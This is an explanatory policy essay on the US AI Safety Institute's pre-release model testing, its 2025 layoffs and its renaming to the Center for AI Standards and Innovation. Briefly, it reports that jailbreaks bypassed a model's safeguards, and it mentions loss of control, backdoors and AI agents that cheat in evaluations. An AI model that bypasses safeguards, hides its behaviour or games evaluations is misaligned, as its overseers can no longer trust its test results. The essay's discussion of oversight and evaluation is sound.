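# How advocates responded when the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

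## The US AI Safety Institute before 2025 and what it could test

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) was a small government body that tested advanced AI models. The Commerce Department set it up in late 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. On June 3, 2025, the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it to focus on national security, voluntary standards and competition. Since autumn 2026, it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

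Some outside groups accepted the new center and argued for keeping and strengthening its testing work, while others described the first renaming as a retreat from AI safety. Which response did more to preserve the government's ability to test advanced AI depends partly on how much ability it had. In January 2025 that ability was limited. AISI had taken part in tests of two models before their release, but it had a few dozen staff at most, no statute of its own and no power to stop a company from releasing a model.

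### A standards agency and an institute without a statute

NIST had roughly 3,400 employees in early 2025, according to Fortune (2025). It develops reliable ways to measure things and publishes methods and standards that companies can choose to adopt. It is not a regulator. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025), a wiki entry, contrasts AISI with the Environmental Protection Agency because AISI could not force a developer to follow its guidelines or block a model it considered unsafe.

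President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, and the Department of Commerce (2023) announced the institute later that week. AISI was to evaluate the most advanced models and help develop standards for their safety, security and testing. It was also to work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content and to cooperate with similar institutes abroad, especially Britain's (UK AISI). The executive order separately required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government. This requirement, the closest the arrangement came to compulsion, lapsed when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

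The institute itself survived the revocation because, as Fortune pointed out, it rested on a Commerce Department decision. But *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, warned that the department could shrink or abolish AISI by administrative action, just as it had created it. Brookings, the Washington think tank, also described the institute as "established on a temporary basis". Opponents drew a harsher conclusion from the lack of a statute. National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024) attacked both the institute's legal basis and its staff, singling out Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher and AISI's head of AI safety, for his estimates of the chance of an AI takeover. The word "regulatory" in the headline does not fit a body that could not issue binding rules,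 but AISI did lack a statute, and its supporters complained of that too.

They wanted Congress to codify the institute, which means writing it and its duties into statute so that an administration could not abolish it on its own. Committees in both chambers advanced bills to do this in 2024, as Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, noted when it urged Congress to finish codifying the institute, but neither bill became law. A later bill for the renamed center, reproduced on the tracking site Bill Sponsor, says that NIST's director "shall establish" the center, which would make establishing it mandatory. That requirement is "Subject to the availability of appropriations", so it would still depend on funding from Congress.

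That condition exists because Congress authorizes and appropriates money separately. An authorization is a law that permits spending up to some level, and an appropriation is a law that provides the money. Congress can authorize a program generously and then appropriate nothing for it. It can also appropriate money for a body that no statute has established, as it did for AISI. NIST's money comes through the annual act for commerce, justice and science, which the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2025 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025) covers. According to Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2025), after an appropriation is signed, officials draft a spending plan, the Commerce Department and the White House budget office review it, and Congress approves it before the funds arrive. An administration therefore keeps some influence over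 how a general appropriation is spent, and a center established by statute could still be left short of money.

### How a pre-deployment test worked

A pre-deployment test evaluates a model before its developer releases it to the public. AISI had no right to demand access to a model, so it needed the developer's consent for every such test. On August 29, 2024, the institute announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* outlines the terms: access to each company's major new models before and after release, joint research on evaluating and reducing risks, and feedback to the companies on possible safety improvements, in collaboration with UK AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reported that the memoranda were not legally binding.

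The first published result was a joint American and British test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on October 22, 2024. Anthropic confirmed the testing in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, and the two institutes published a technical report on November 19. Staff first ran draft versions of their tests on a practice set of tasks and checked the results by hand for faults in the setup that might make the model seem weaker than it was. They then corrected the prompts and software and ran the full set (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Anthropic received the initial findings before it released the model. The public summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, mentions no changes Anthropic made in response.

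Many of the tests treated the model as an agent, meaning a system that takes a series of actions with software tools. The evaluators' program sent the model a task description, a list of its tools and a record of the steps so far. The model wrote its reasoning and proposed a command. The program ran the command in an isolated virtual computer, added the output to the record and sent everything back to the model, repeating this until the model finished or ran out of steps. The two institutes ran separate tests in four areas and compared the new model with its predecessor and with two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o. These comparisons help in judging risk because a new model adds less danger if the public has already had the same dangerous abilities for months.

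In biology, AISI tested the model on the 1,166 multiple-choice questions in five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical laboratory problems that includes scores from PhD-level experts for comparison. The model did markedly worse than the experts on cloning procedures, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, roughly matched them on tables, and slightly beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. It needed a programming tool loaded with biology software to beat them on sequences, and fell well short of them without it. Testing the model only in a chat window would therefore have underestimated what a user with ordinary software could get out of it. AISI did not test knowledge of biological weapons in this exercise, and UK AISI withheld its own biology findings.

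AISI tested cyber abilities with Cybench, a public collection of 40 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. Each model had ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt. The new Sonnet solved 32.5 percent of the challenges at least once, compared with 35 percent for the best comparison model. That is 13 challenges against 14, a difference well inside the margin of error. The models' shared limit may be more informative, since none of the four solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes.

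UK AISI ran 47 cyber challenges, including 32 it had developed privately, partly to reduce the risk that a model had already seen the answers in its training data. Reviewers graded the challenges by the skill a person would need to solve them. At the level of an apprentice with one to three years' professional experience, the new model solved five of 14 tasks (36 percent) and its predecessor solved four (29 percent). The testers also gave the model hints on some tasks it had failed, to find out how much human help it would have needed to succeed. On one network attack, the model worked out a correct plan with an operator's help but still could not carry it out.

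The third area was software and AI development, which mattered because a model that can improve other models might help someone build a more dangerous one. AISI gave the model nine machine-learning problems from a public benchmark, scoring it from 0 percent for no improvement on the starting solution to 100 percent for the best human result. The new Sonnet averaged 57 percent, and the best comparison model 48 percent. The report found no statistically significant gain over the older Sonnet. On UK AISI's own tasks, the new model scored 66 percent in software engineering, against 64 percent for the best comparison model, and 47 percent in general reasoning, against 35 percent.

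The clearest finding was that the model's safeguards, the defenses meant to make it refuse harmful requests, could be bypassed. AISI tried publicly available "jailbreaks", inputs designed to bypass those defenses, and they worked in most cases. UK AISI added its own private jailbreaks and routinely bypassed the safeguards. NIST noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' systems, and that the result alone was not enough to determine how risky the model was.

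US AISI and UK AISI warned readers not to take the results as an indication of whether the model was safe or appropriate to release. They called the findings preliminary, citing the short period of access and the narrow range of tests. They had also spent far less on running the models than a person's time on the same tasks would have cost, so the scores may understate what a determined user could achieve. Much of US AISI's share of the published work relied on benchmarks that anyone could download, so a university laboratory could have run most of those tests after the release. The agreements gave US AISI access before the release and a channel to the developer while the developer could still make changes, which a university laboratory would not have had.

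### Evaluation capacity and the January 2025 baseline

In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published their second joint pre-deployment test, of OpenAI's o1. It covered biology, cyber abilities and software development but had no section on safeguards. That autumn, AISI had also worked with the British and Singaporean institutes to run three standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had already released. NIST presented this as practice in joint testing, and the participants acknowledged that some of the benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal anything new about the model.

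AISI's funding is hard to determine. Senate Democrats announced "up to $10 million" to establish the institute in the fiscal 2024 appropriations bill, and President Biden signed the spending package in March 2024, as Ripon Advance reported. For fiscal 2025, NIST (2024) requested $47.7 million and 44 positions for AI research, testing and standards. House Republicans sought a 6 percent cut to NIST, according to Axios (2024), and Congress had still not settled the year's budget in January 2025. It eventually held NIST's research account flat at $857 million, of which Szakal listed $10.0 million for AI. That figure covers AI work across NIST, so AISI's own budget can't be determined from it.

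The US institute had "more than two dozen" staff across Washington and San Francisco, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute director leaves role* (2025), a news report from early February 2025 copied on the blog Awesome Capital. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* says it had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. The US institute could also draw on an industry consortium, which had more than 280 member organizations by December 2024, according to EA Crux Project. The members, including AI developers, banks, universities and nonprofits, helped develop guidelines and standards.

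"Evaluation capacity" here means the government's ability to test AI, judged by seven things that an outsider can at least partly observe. Budget and headcount alone would be a poor measure, because even a well-funded office can only study what is already on the market unless it has access to unreleased models. It also needs staff to make use of that access.

| Part of evaluation capacity | How to observe it | Position in January 2025 |
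|---|---|---|
| Money | Appropriations and spending plans, ideally with a separate line for the testing body | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2024; the 2025 budget unsettled |
| Staff | Headcount, and how many of those people run tests | More than two dozen in total |
| Access to models | Signed agreements, and whether access comes before release | Non-binding agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI |
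| Tests completed | Models tested, the areas covered and the timing relative to release | Two joint pre-deployment tests, and one joint trial on a public model |
| Publication | Whether results appear, how soon, and with how much detail on method | Technical reports on both pre-deployment tests |
| Independence | Who chooses the tests, and who can delay or alter the findings | Testers ran their own evaluations; developers controlled access, and Commerce controlled the institute |
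| Legal standing | The text of statutes, executive orders and agreements | No statute; the executive order of 2023 revoked |

The parts of testing capacity do not add up to a single score, and one can grow while another shrinks. A government might sign more agreements but publish less, and whether its capacity had grown would depend on the purpose of the testing. Outsiders need published results to check the government's work, but officials who need a private warning about a cyber threat do not. Counting published tests also misses any work the institute kept confidential and treats a shallow test the same as a thorough one.

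Independence is probably the hardest of the seven to judge from outside. In the Sonnet test, two governments ran their own evaluations and compared notes, which offers some protection against either one's mistakes, and they published an unflattering result about the safeguards. But AISI could test only what a company chose to hand over, and leading developers were among those asking Congress to make the institute permanent, as the Center for AI Policy itself noted. National Review called this regulatory capture, in which companies turn a regulator to their own advantage. The developers may simply have found a competent government tester useful, and easy to cooperate with because it could not stop them. Two published tests of two cooperative companies are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

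## The threatened layoffs and the first defense of the institute, February to May 2025

A Commerce Department decision had created AISI, so its future after January 2025 depended mostly on the next Commerce Secretary. On his first day in office, President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI but announced no plan for the institute. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote four questions for Congress to ask Trump's nominee, the financier Howard Lutnick. The first was how he would keep AISI a leading institution.

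Lutnick's confirmation hearing on January 29 was encouraging for NIST as a whole. He called the agency an "essential hub of knowledge" within the government and said he was excited to oversee it (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*). MeriTalk reported that he wanted a "light touch model in AI" and cited NIST's cybersecurity standards as an example. Inside Global Tech noted that countries around the world had adopted those standards. But Lutnick could have kept to these statements even if NIST only wrote AI standards and never tested a model. Senator Maria Cantwell raised the institute more directly in written questions published by the Senate Commerce Committee, where she reminded him of her 2024 bill to authorize it.

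On February 4, five advocacy groups (ARI, the Center for AI Policy, Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Progress) wrote to Senate leaders in favor of his confirmation. Axios (2025) reported that they endorsed his positions on export controls, chip manufacturing, energy for data centers and standard-setting at NIST. In the letter, they credited him with a "keen understanding" of the challenges AI creates (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025). Their endorsement is very unlikely to have decided the vote in a Republican-majority Senate, but it gave them some claim on his attention, which they needed within three weeks.

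### A departing director and the Paris summit

Elizabeth Kelly, AISI's first director, left on February 5. Dastin reported for Reuters that it was unclear what the administration planned for the institute, although Kelly said in her farewell post that its future was "bright". NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year, so neither body had a permanent head to argue its case inside the department.

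AISI's technical staff also missed the international AI summit in Paris on February 10 and 11. The administration canceled their trips, according to three people cited in Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025). It also canceled plans for other Commerce officials and the Department of Homeland Security to attend, and sent staff from the White House science office with Vice President JD Vance. The decision may therefore not have been aimed at AISI, but it kept the institute away from the foreign counterparts it was supposed to cooperate with. Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety".

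Days later, Britain announced that it would rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. ARI's president, Brad Carson, responded in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, a statement published by MacKenzie, that "the title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on." He argued that security and safety "go hand in hand", since a country cannot be secure if its AI is unsafe. The statement also noted that Representative Jay Obernolte's late-2024 bill would rename AISI the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, so ARI already expected the question of renaming to come up in Washington.

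Four months later, defenders of the renamed American center would also take the position that a government may call its testing body whatever it likes as long as the testing continues. But the British institute's work had changed along with its name. Meyer reported that the British government explicitly said the institute would stop working on social issues such as bias and AI-driven disinformation. Anyone who accepts a new name on the condition that the work continues therefore has to decide which work must continue, and Carson's formula, AI that is "safe, secure and beneficial", was too broad to settle that.

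### Why a rule about new employees threatened AISI

On February 19, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, about 15 percent of its workforce, including 74 postdoctoral researchers. At CHIPS for America, the program that subsidizes domestic semiconductor production, the cuts would cover 57 percent of the incentives staff and 67 percent of the research staff. Axios gave no number for AISI but predicted that the cuts would leave it "gutted". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) gave a similar total and reported that some employees had already received verbal notice. Some of Bloomberg's sources said officials had not made a final decision on how many people would go.

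The plan covered probationary employees. New federal staff usually serve about a year of probation, during which an agency can dismiss them far more easily than established colleagues. The administration and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, were using this status to choose whom to dismiss across the government. This method did not measure the value of anyone's work, and it affected the government's newest programs most. AISI was little more than a year old, and most of its staff were still on probation. AI specialists elsewhere in the government were often new too. Lawfare described a Biden-era recruitment drive that had brought in 250 AI practitioners by October 2024.

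It was therefore hard to tell whether the administration objected to AISI or was only including it in a general cut. Axios (2025) left the question open on February 20, but noted that Vance's speech had led observers to expect a change of focus even if every employee stayed. If the dismissals followed automatically from a rule about start dates, a quiet exemption could save the staff without any argument about AI safety, but if officials disliked the institute's purpose, its supporters would have to persuade them that the same people were useful for something else.

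### Appeals to safety and appeals to competition

Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, made the most direct appeal to safety. In *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025), he argued that the government had only recently begun serious work on AI safety, so most of its experts on catastrophic risk had only recently left the private sector. Dismissing recent hires under the probation rule would therefore remove almost exactly those people, and with them the "eyes and ears" that the country needed to notice when AI was likely to create nuclear or biological dangers. Green-Lowe considered the savings trivial by comparison.

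Green-Lowe asked for exemptions for NIST's AI experts and for a public explanation from Lutnick, whom the Senate had confirmed that week. Musk had just bid $97 billion for control of OpenAI, saying he wanted to make it a "safety-focused force for good" again. Citing that goal, Green-Lowe urged DOGE to keep NIST's experts.

The point about recruitment was strong, because a government that dismissed these specialists would struggle to hire them back from companies that paid much more. Green-Lowe's claim that AISI was "the only office protecting us against catastrophe" was weaker. The institute could not block a model, and its published tests covered general laboratory biology and had no section on nuclear risks. Its private work may have gone further, but on the public record he was defending what AISI might become at least as much as what it had done.

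Alexandra Reeve Givens, chief executive of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that works on civil rights in technology policy, made a more modest case. She told Meyer that closing AISI would give American companies no competitive advantage and would set back work on the safety and effectiveness of AI products. She described the institute's job as "basic, commonsense" coordination that the whole industry depended on. She brought up competitiveness only to deny that the country had to sacrifice safety work to get ahead, and she did not rely on catastrophic risk or on China.

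Carson did invoke China, calling cuts at the agency responsible for American leadership in AI "a gift to China" that would hurt the United States in the long run. He also told Axios that losing so many technical employees would "gravely undermine" the country's ability to lead. He did not explain in either statement how testing an American model for dangerous abilities would help the United States compete. Two former Commerce officials who also spoke to Axios came closer to an explanation. One, who was not named, said that the government would see less of what the most powerful models could do, and that Lutnick would lose influence over large decisions about them. The other, Jim Secreto, argued that the administration should keep and expand its nonpartisan technical staff even if it wanted a different policy, because it would need them to carry that policy out.

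Secreto's argument was the most useful of these to an institute facing a change of government, because Trump and Lutnick could accept it without agreeing with anything Biden had wanted. Others attacked the administration for inconsistency. Jason Corso, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told The Hill that the cuts felt "almost like a Trojan horse", with a promise of American leadership concealing the dismantling of federal support for it. Three House Democrats wrote to Lutnick on February 25 that the dismissals would damage the semiconductor program and the country's ability to compete with China. Broadband Breakfast's *DOGE Hits NIST, Sparks Industry Concerns* (2025) quoted their letter.

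The competition argument suited its audience better than Green-Lowe's did. Officials who had applauded Vance's speech already wanted to beat China, but they were unlikely to spare an office because it worried about catastrophe. However, an official could accept everything Carson said about leadership and still close the part of AISI that tested American models, as long as NIST kept writing standards and examining foreign models. Green-Lowe's argument would protect that testing specifically, if anyone in power listened to it. Both Carson and Green-Lowe spoke of national security, and their organizations found common ground there in March.

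### The dismissals of March 3

NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees on March 3, about 15 percent of the number reported in February and about 2 percent of the agency's staff. Axios (2025) reported that 42 of them worked in the CHIPS offices and that none were technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gave the same totals but described the 42 as hired under special powers in the CHIPS and Science Act that let NIST recruit experts in several critical technologies. That group could be wider than the semiconductor program's staff.

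Neither outlet reported how many of the 73 worked at AISI. If Axios was right about technical staff, the institute kept the people who ran its tests but may have lost some policy or administrative staff. A count of dismissals also leaves out people who resigned, as Kelly had. Still, the outcome was far from what Meyer expected in February, when he wrote that AISI was "effectively done for".

A court order briefly reversed the dismissals but gave NIST no working staff back. On March 13, a federal court in Maryland temporarily blocked the firing of probationary staff at Commerce and several other departments. Four days later, Commerce began reinstating its dismissed staff on administrative leave, according to Bloomberg Law's *Commerce Moves to Reinstate Terminated Employees Per Court Order* (2025). An appeals court allowed the firings again on April 9. Douglas and Volcovici reported for Reuters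 that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), another Commerce agency, then dismissed its reinstated workers a second time. Those workers had been paid during their leave but were not allowed to work. The NIST employees were probably dismissed again too, since the department's acting general counsel had signed both the reinstatement letter and the later dismissal memo, but the Reuters report covers only NOAA.

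It is unclear whether the February campaign was the reason NIST dismissed 73 people instead of the threatened 497. The groups protested on February 19 and 20, and twelve days later NIST made the smaller cut and spared its technical staff, much as Green-Lowe had asked. Other explanations fit these events equally well. Officials had not settled the number when the first reports appeared. A California court had since ruled that the government's personnel office lacked the authority to order agencies to fire people, and that office had softened its guidance. The National Science Foundation was already taking dismissed employees back, though the groups' statements were not about that agency. Axios had also noted that DOGE was recalling workers in other agencies after discovering that they did critical work.

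AISI's technical staff survived a cut that could have removed most of them, at a time when the institute had no director and no statute establishing it. Neither Axios nor Nextgov reported any official crediting the advocates or the industry with the smaller number of layoffs. The protests may have helped someone inside Commerce argue for exempting technical staff, but they may also have come after that decision or had no effect on it.

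### The March letters

Industry groups joined the defense after the dismissals. On March 6, the Telecommunications Industry Association and several cybersecurity and technology groups wrote to Lutnick to ask him to reconsider the dismissals, chiefly because of NIST's role in cybersecurity standards. On March 10, eight organizations sent him another letter, about AI. The i2Coalition's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025) gives its full text. ARI and the Center for AI Policy signed it, along with trade associations such as TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include some of the largest technology companies.

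The signatories credited Trump with NIST's AI work, tracing it to his 2019 executive order and the standards plan that followed. They praised its "light-touch, non-regulatory approach" and warned that downsizing NIST would weaken American industry worldwide. They conceded "the need to shift priorities toward a security-focused approach", with economic growth as a further aim. FedScoop's *NIST cuts would put US behind AI eightball* described the letter as a warning from the technology industry, and the letter largely reads that way.

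The letter does not name AISI or use the word "safety". Three weeks earlier, the Center for AI Policy had warned of nuclear and biological catastrophe. The letter differs partly because a joint letter can contain only what every signatory will accept, and trade associations had little reason to sign a statement about catastrophe. The two advocacy groups gained allies that a business-minded secretary was likely to listen to, but had to make a vaguer request. Lutnick could have closed the institute and still satisfied the letter by keeping NIST's AI standards and risk guidance.

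Other proposals that spring did name AISI. TechTarget reported that Hodan Omaar, a think-tank analyst, recommended that the government preserve the institute but refocus it on foundational standards for governing AI. She made the recommendation in the consultation on the administration's planned AI Action Plan. The most detailed of these proposals, also submitted to the consultation, came from a company whose models AISI had tested.

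### OpenAI's "front door"

OpenAI's submission of March 13 was one of more than 10,000 public comments, according to Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*. In it, Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, proposed giving AI developers a single "front door" to the federal government. The Commerce Department would oversee it, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute". Participation would be voluntary. Participating companies would work with officials on the risks and abilities of their models, and could use test facilities on the secure premises of federal agencies. The same body would coordinate technical standards for evaluating frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at the time) and for protecting them against national security risks. It would also examine foreign models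 for hidden "back doors" and give American companies classified intelligence about threats.

In return, participating companies would get an easier route to government contracts, protection for the information they shared and, most valuable, relief from state laws on the security of frontier models. Lehane's example of such a law was California's SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models had the governor not vetoed it in 2024. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that this relief, known as preemption because federal law overrides state law on the same subject, would require an act of Congress. He was blunter in a Bloomberg interview carried by Insurance Journal (2025), saying that part of the incentive for cooperating should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff".

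Carvão and colleagues summed up the idea as "speed over scrutiny". That is a fair description of the proposed exemption from state law, but less fair to the proposed testing. AISI had spent 2024 running mostly public benchmarks with short periods of access, and secure facilities and classified intelligence would have let it examine dangers that such benchmarks miss. A company that could lose its protection from state law would also have had a reason to keep cooperating, which the existing memoranda did not provide. The proposal's weakness is that Lehane included no consequence for a model that performed badly, so a developer could have gained immunity from state safety rules by submitting to tests whose results it was free to ignore.

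The proposal also bears on National Review's charge of regulatory capture against AISI. OpenAI had now said openly that much of what it wanted from a stronger federal tester was protection from other regulators. This does not mean AISI had been lenient with OpenAI's models, but the company was supporting a voluntary body with legal benefits attached. The Center for AI Policy also wanted the government to examine advanced models, but its response to the consultation called for mandatory national security audits.

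### Pressure on the content of the work

While these groups argued about staff and structure, the administration had begun to influence what NIST's scientists studied. In January, Trump had ordered that American AI be free of "ideological bias". Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that by April the order was reaching government scientists and their outside partners. She wrote that it raised questions about how Republican priorities might shape the study and evaluation of powerful models at NIST, which had long guarded its reputation for staying out of politics.

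Such an instruction could lead to new tests for political slant in a model's answers, which scientists can measure. It could also discourage research on discrimination, if officials considered it ideological. The February protests and the March letters had mostly been about jobs, money and NIST's general role, but an agency could keep all its testers while its political superiors narrowed the questions they were allowed to investigate. By the end of May, Lutnick had still not said publicly what he intended to do with AISI.

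## What the renaming of June 3, 2025 changed and what it kept

On May 29, five days before Lutnick announced the change, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) gave the intended new name and described an early draft of the press release. The draft left the institute with largely the same responsibilities, including work with other countries. The name Lutnick announced on June 3 no longer included "safety," and the work with other countries included opposing their regulation of American technology.

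He gave his reasons that evening at a black-tie gala in Washington, whose sponsors included OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The Georgetown Dish's *Washington Dresses Up for AI* quoted him as calling AI safety "sort of an opinion-based model" and Commerce "the standards department". He again cited NIST's cybersecurity work as the example to follow. But he also imagined a customer asking "Is this a safe model?" and wanting to know whether anyone had checked it, according to a Deadline report reprinted by the host, the Washington AI Network. He added that "we're not going to regulate it".

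AISI's founders would have disputed the word "opinion". NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* records that their May 2024 strategy rested on the principle that AI safety depends on science, and that it listed the lack of standardized metrics and proven test methods among the problems to solve. Lutnick was asking for much the same thing, reliable measurement, under a different name.

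### The six assignments compared with AISI's mission

The gala speech was too vague to define the new center's responsibilities. Commerce's press office did not immediately answer when CIO Dive asked how the old and new bodies differed, so the best guide was the press release, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

AISI had no single founding charter to compare with it. The most detailed account of AISI's duties is a national security memorandum issued by the Biden White House (2024) on October 24, 2024. The May 2024 strategy describes AISI's broader goals, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes its work with other agencies.

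| Assignment in June 2025 | AISI's earlier mission | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards | Guidance on risks to safety, security and trustworthiness, including the use of AI to harass or impersonate people | Kept, but narrowed to security |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks | Voluntary testing before and after release, for cyber, biological and chemical risks, system autonomy and other risks, and for risks to civil rights where appropriate | Agreements and evaluations kept; range of risks narrowed |
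| Assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition | Benchmarks for general abilities such as mathematics and coding | Capability testing kept; the focus on adversaries, adoption and competition new |
| Look for security weaknesses, backdoors and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems | No equivalent duty | New |
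| Develop methods and run evaluations with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and intelligence agencies | A taskforce with Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health | Kept |
| Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation and secure American dominance of international standards | Cooperation with AI safety institutes abroad | New; cooperation dropped from the text |
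| None | Partnerships with universities and civil society; authentication of AI-generated content | Dropped |

FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* concluded that the body's primary role "appears to be more or less the same". That is fair for the second and fifth assignments, on which most of the testing depended. The center also stayed inside NIST. A week after the renaming, NIST (2025) told its outside advisory committee that the center would work with the agency's Information Technology Laboratory, which had its own AI programs.

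One of the phrases that critics disliked was older than the renaming. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Serena Oduro (2025) of the research group Data & Society objected to calling the center "industry's primary point of contact" in the government. She saw this as a departure from AISI's mission of working with universities and civil society as well as companies. But the 2024 memorandum had already made AISI the government's primary point of contact with private AI developers. The memorandum had also called for deeper partnerships with academia and civil society. Commerce mentioned neither in the June text, and that omission is the change Oduro identified.

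The same kind of omission narrowed the list of risks. For AISI's pre-deployment tests, the memorandum listed cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, "system autonomy, and other risks as appropriate". The June list keeps only the first three, in the same order, so whoever drafted it probably worked from the older wording and chose where to cut. The interagency taskforce covered even more risks, according to MeriTalk, including nuclear security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. It means little that the June list leaves out nuclear risks, however, because the memorandum had already assigned the lead on those to the Department of Energy.

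The renaming also removed civil rights from the institute's purpose. Under the memorandum, voluntary testing was to address privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression "as appropriate". AISI had made little use of this provision, and neither of its published pre-deployment tests had a section on discrimination. Oduro herself described getting NIST to take up such concerns under Biden as "an uphill battle". In November 2023, at the first workshop NIST held toward creating AISI, she had asked that every working group address them. The organizers instead turned the proposed group on society and technology into one on safety and security. Researchers might have used the civil rights purpose later, but removing it ended very little published testing.

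The additions were more substantial. Commerce assigned the center to check foreign models for backdoors, which are hidden features that let someone who knows about them bypass a system's defenses or change its behavior. OpenAI had suggested in March that the government do this, although nothing in Commerce's statement shows that OpenAI's submission was the reason. The center depended less on companies' cooperation for this work, because several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The center could download and test those models without asking anyone, which it could not do with an unreleased American model.

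Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* identified the sixth assignment as the new international focus. AISI had helped found a network of similar institutes to develop common methods, and Oduro thought the new wording put that network in doubt. The cooperation continued. NIST later posted testing practices from an international network with "measurement" and "evaluation" in its name, and the center kept working with UK AISI. But the center now had to cooperate while also following an instruction to resist other governments' rules.

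### Loss of control and the word "demonstrable"

Commerce told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." The listed risks are only examples, so the list does not exclude loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct or stop it. Whether loss of control qualifies depends on the meaning of "demonstrable," which Commerce did not define.

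"Demonstrable" makes more sense if it means that testers can measure the dangerous ability, whether or not the harm has happened. An official could argue for excluding loss of control because nobody had demonstrated it, but the same argument would exclude biosecurity, which is on the list even though there was no known case in June 2025 of anyone using an AI model to carry out a biological attack. If "demonstrable" means measurable, much of the work on loss of control qualifies. Under the memorandum, AISI was asked to test whether models could act maliciously on their own or automate the development of other dangerous models, and it had already measured how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved machine-learning problems.

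Commerce directed the center to look for "covert, malicious behavior", which is close to what loss-of-control researchers worry about, but only in adversaries' systems. An American model that hid its behavior from its own developer would fall under the second assignment, if at all.

Later work suggests that the center's staff took the broad view. The six assignments are still on the page for NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The same page features a research post on AI agents that cheat in evaluations, and by autumn 2026 NIST had also published practices for handling incidents while developers train and test their systems. The June 2025 wording evidently allowed both but did not require them, so a less interested leadership could have ignored the whole subject without departing from its instructions.

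### Publication and testing before release

Commerce did not promise to publish any test results. The 2024 memorandum had not required publication either, and AISI had published its technical reports by choice. The memorandum did require AISI to give feedback to developers and to report to the president at least once a year on its findings and whether any fixes had worked. The June statement does not mention the annual report, or a rule that other agencies share their test results with AISI within 30 days, and Commerce did not indicate whether these duties continued. Outsiders could not tell from the new remit who, apart from the center's own superiors, would learn that a model had done badly.

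Commerce also dropped the word "pre-deployment". The memorandum had called for an "enduring capability" to test models before release, and the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for access at that stage. Commerce now spoke only of "unclassified evaluations", which the center could run on products already on sale. It did not mention the two existing agreements, although the access they provided was the most valuable thing AISI had obtained from the companies. The agreements survived. Eleven months later, in May 2026, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that officials had renegotiated both to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, and that the center would conduct pre-deployment evaluations.

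### Testing an industry while promoting it

Lutnick said that the center would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". Some tension between evaluating and enhancing was unavoidable in the Commerce Department, which exists partly to promote American business. AISI had also promised to facilitate "safe and responsible" innovation, and NIST has long worked closely with the industries whose products it measures. Lutnick could argue that honest testing helps those industries, since customers have more reason to buy a product that a competent outsider has checked.

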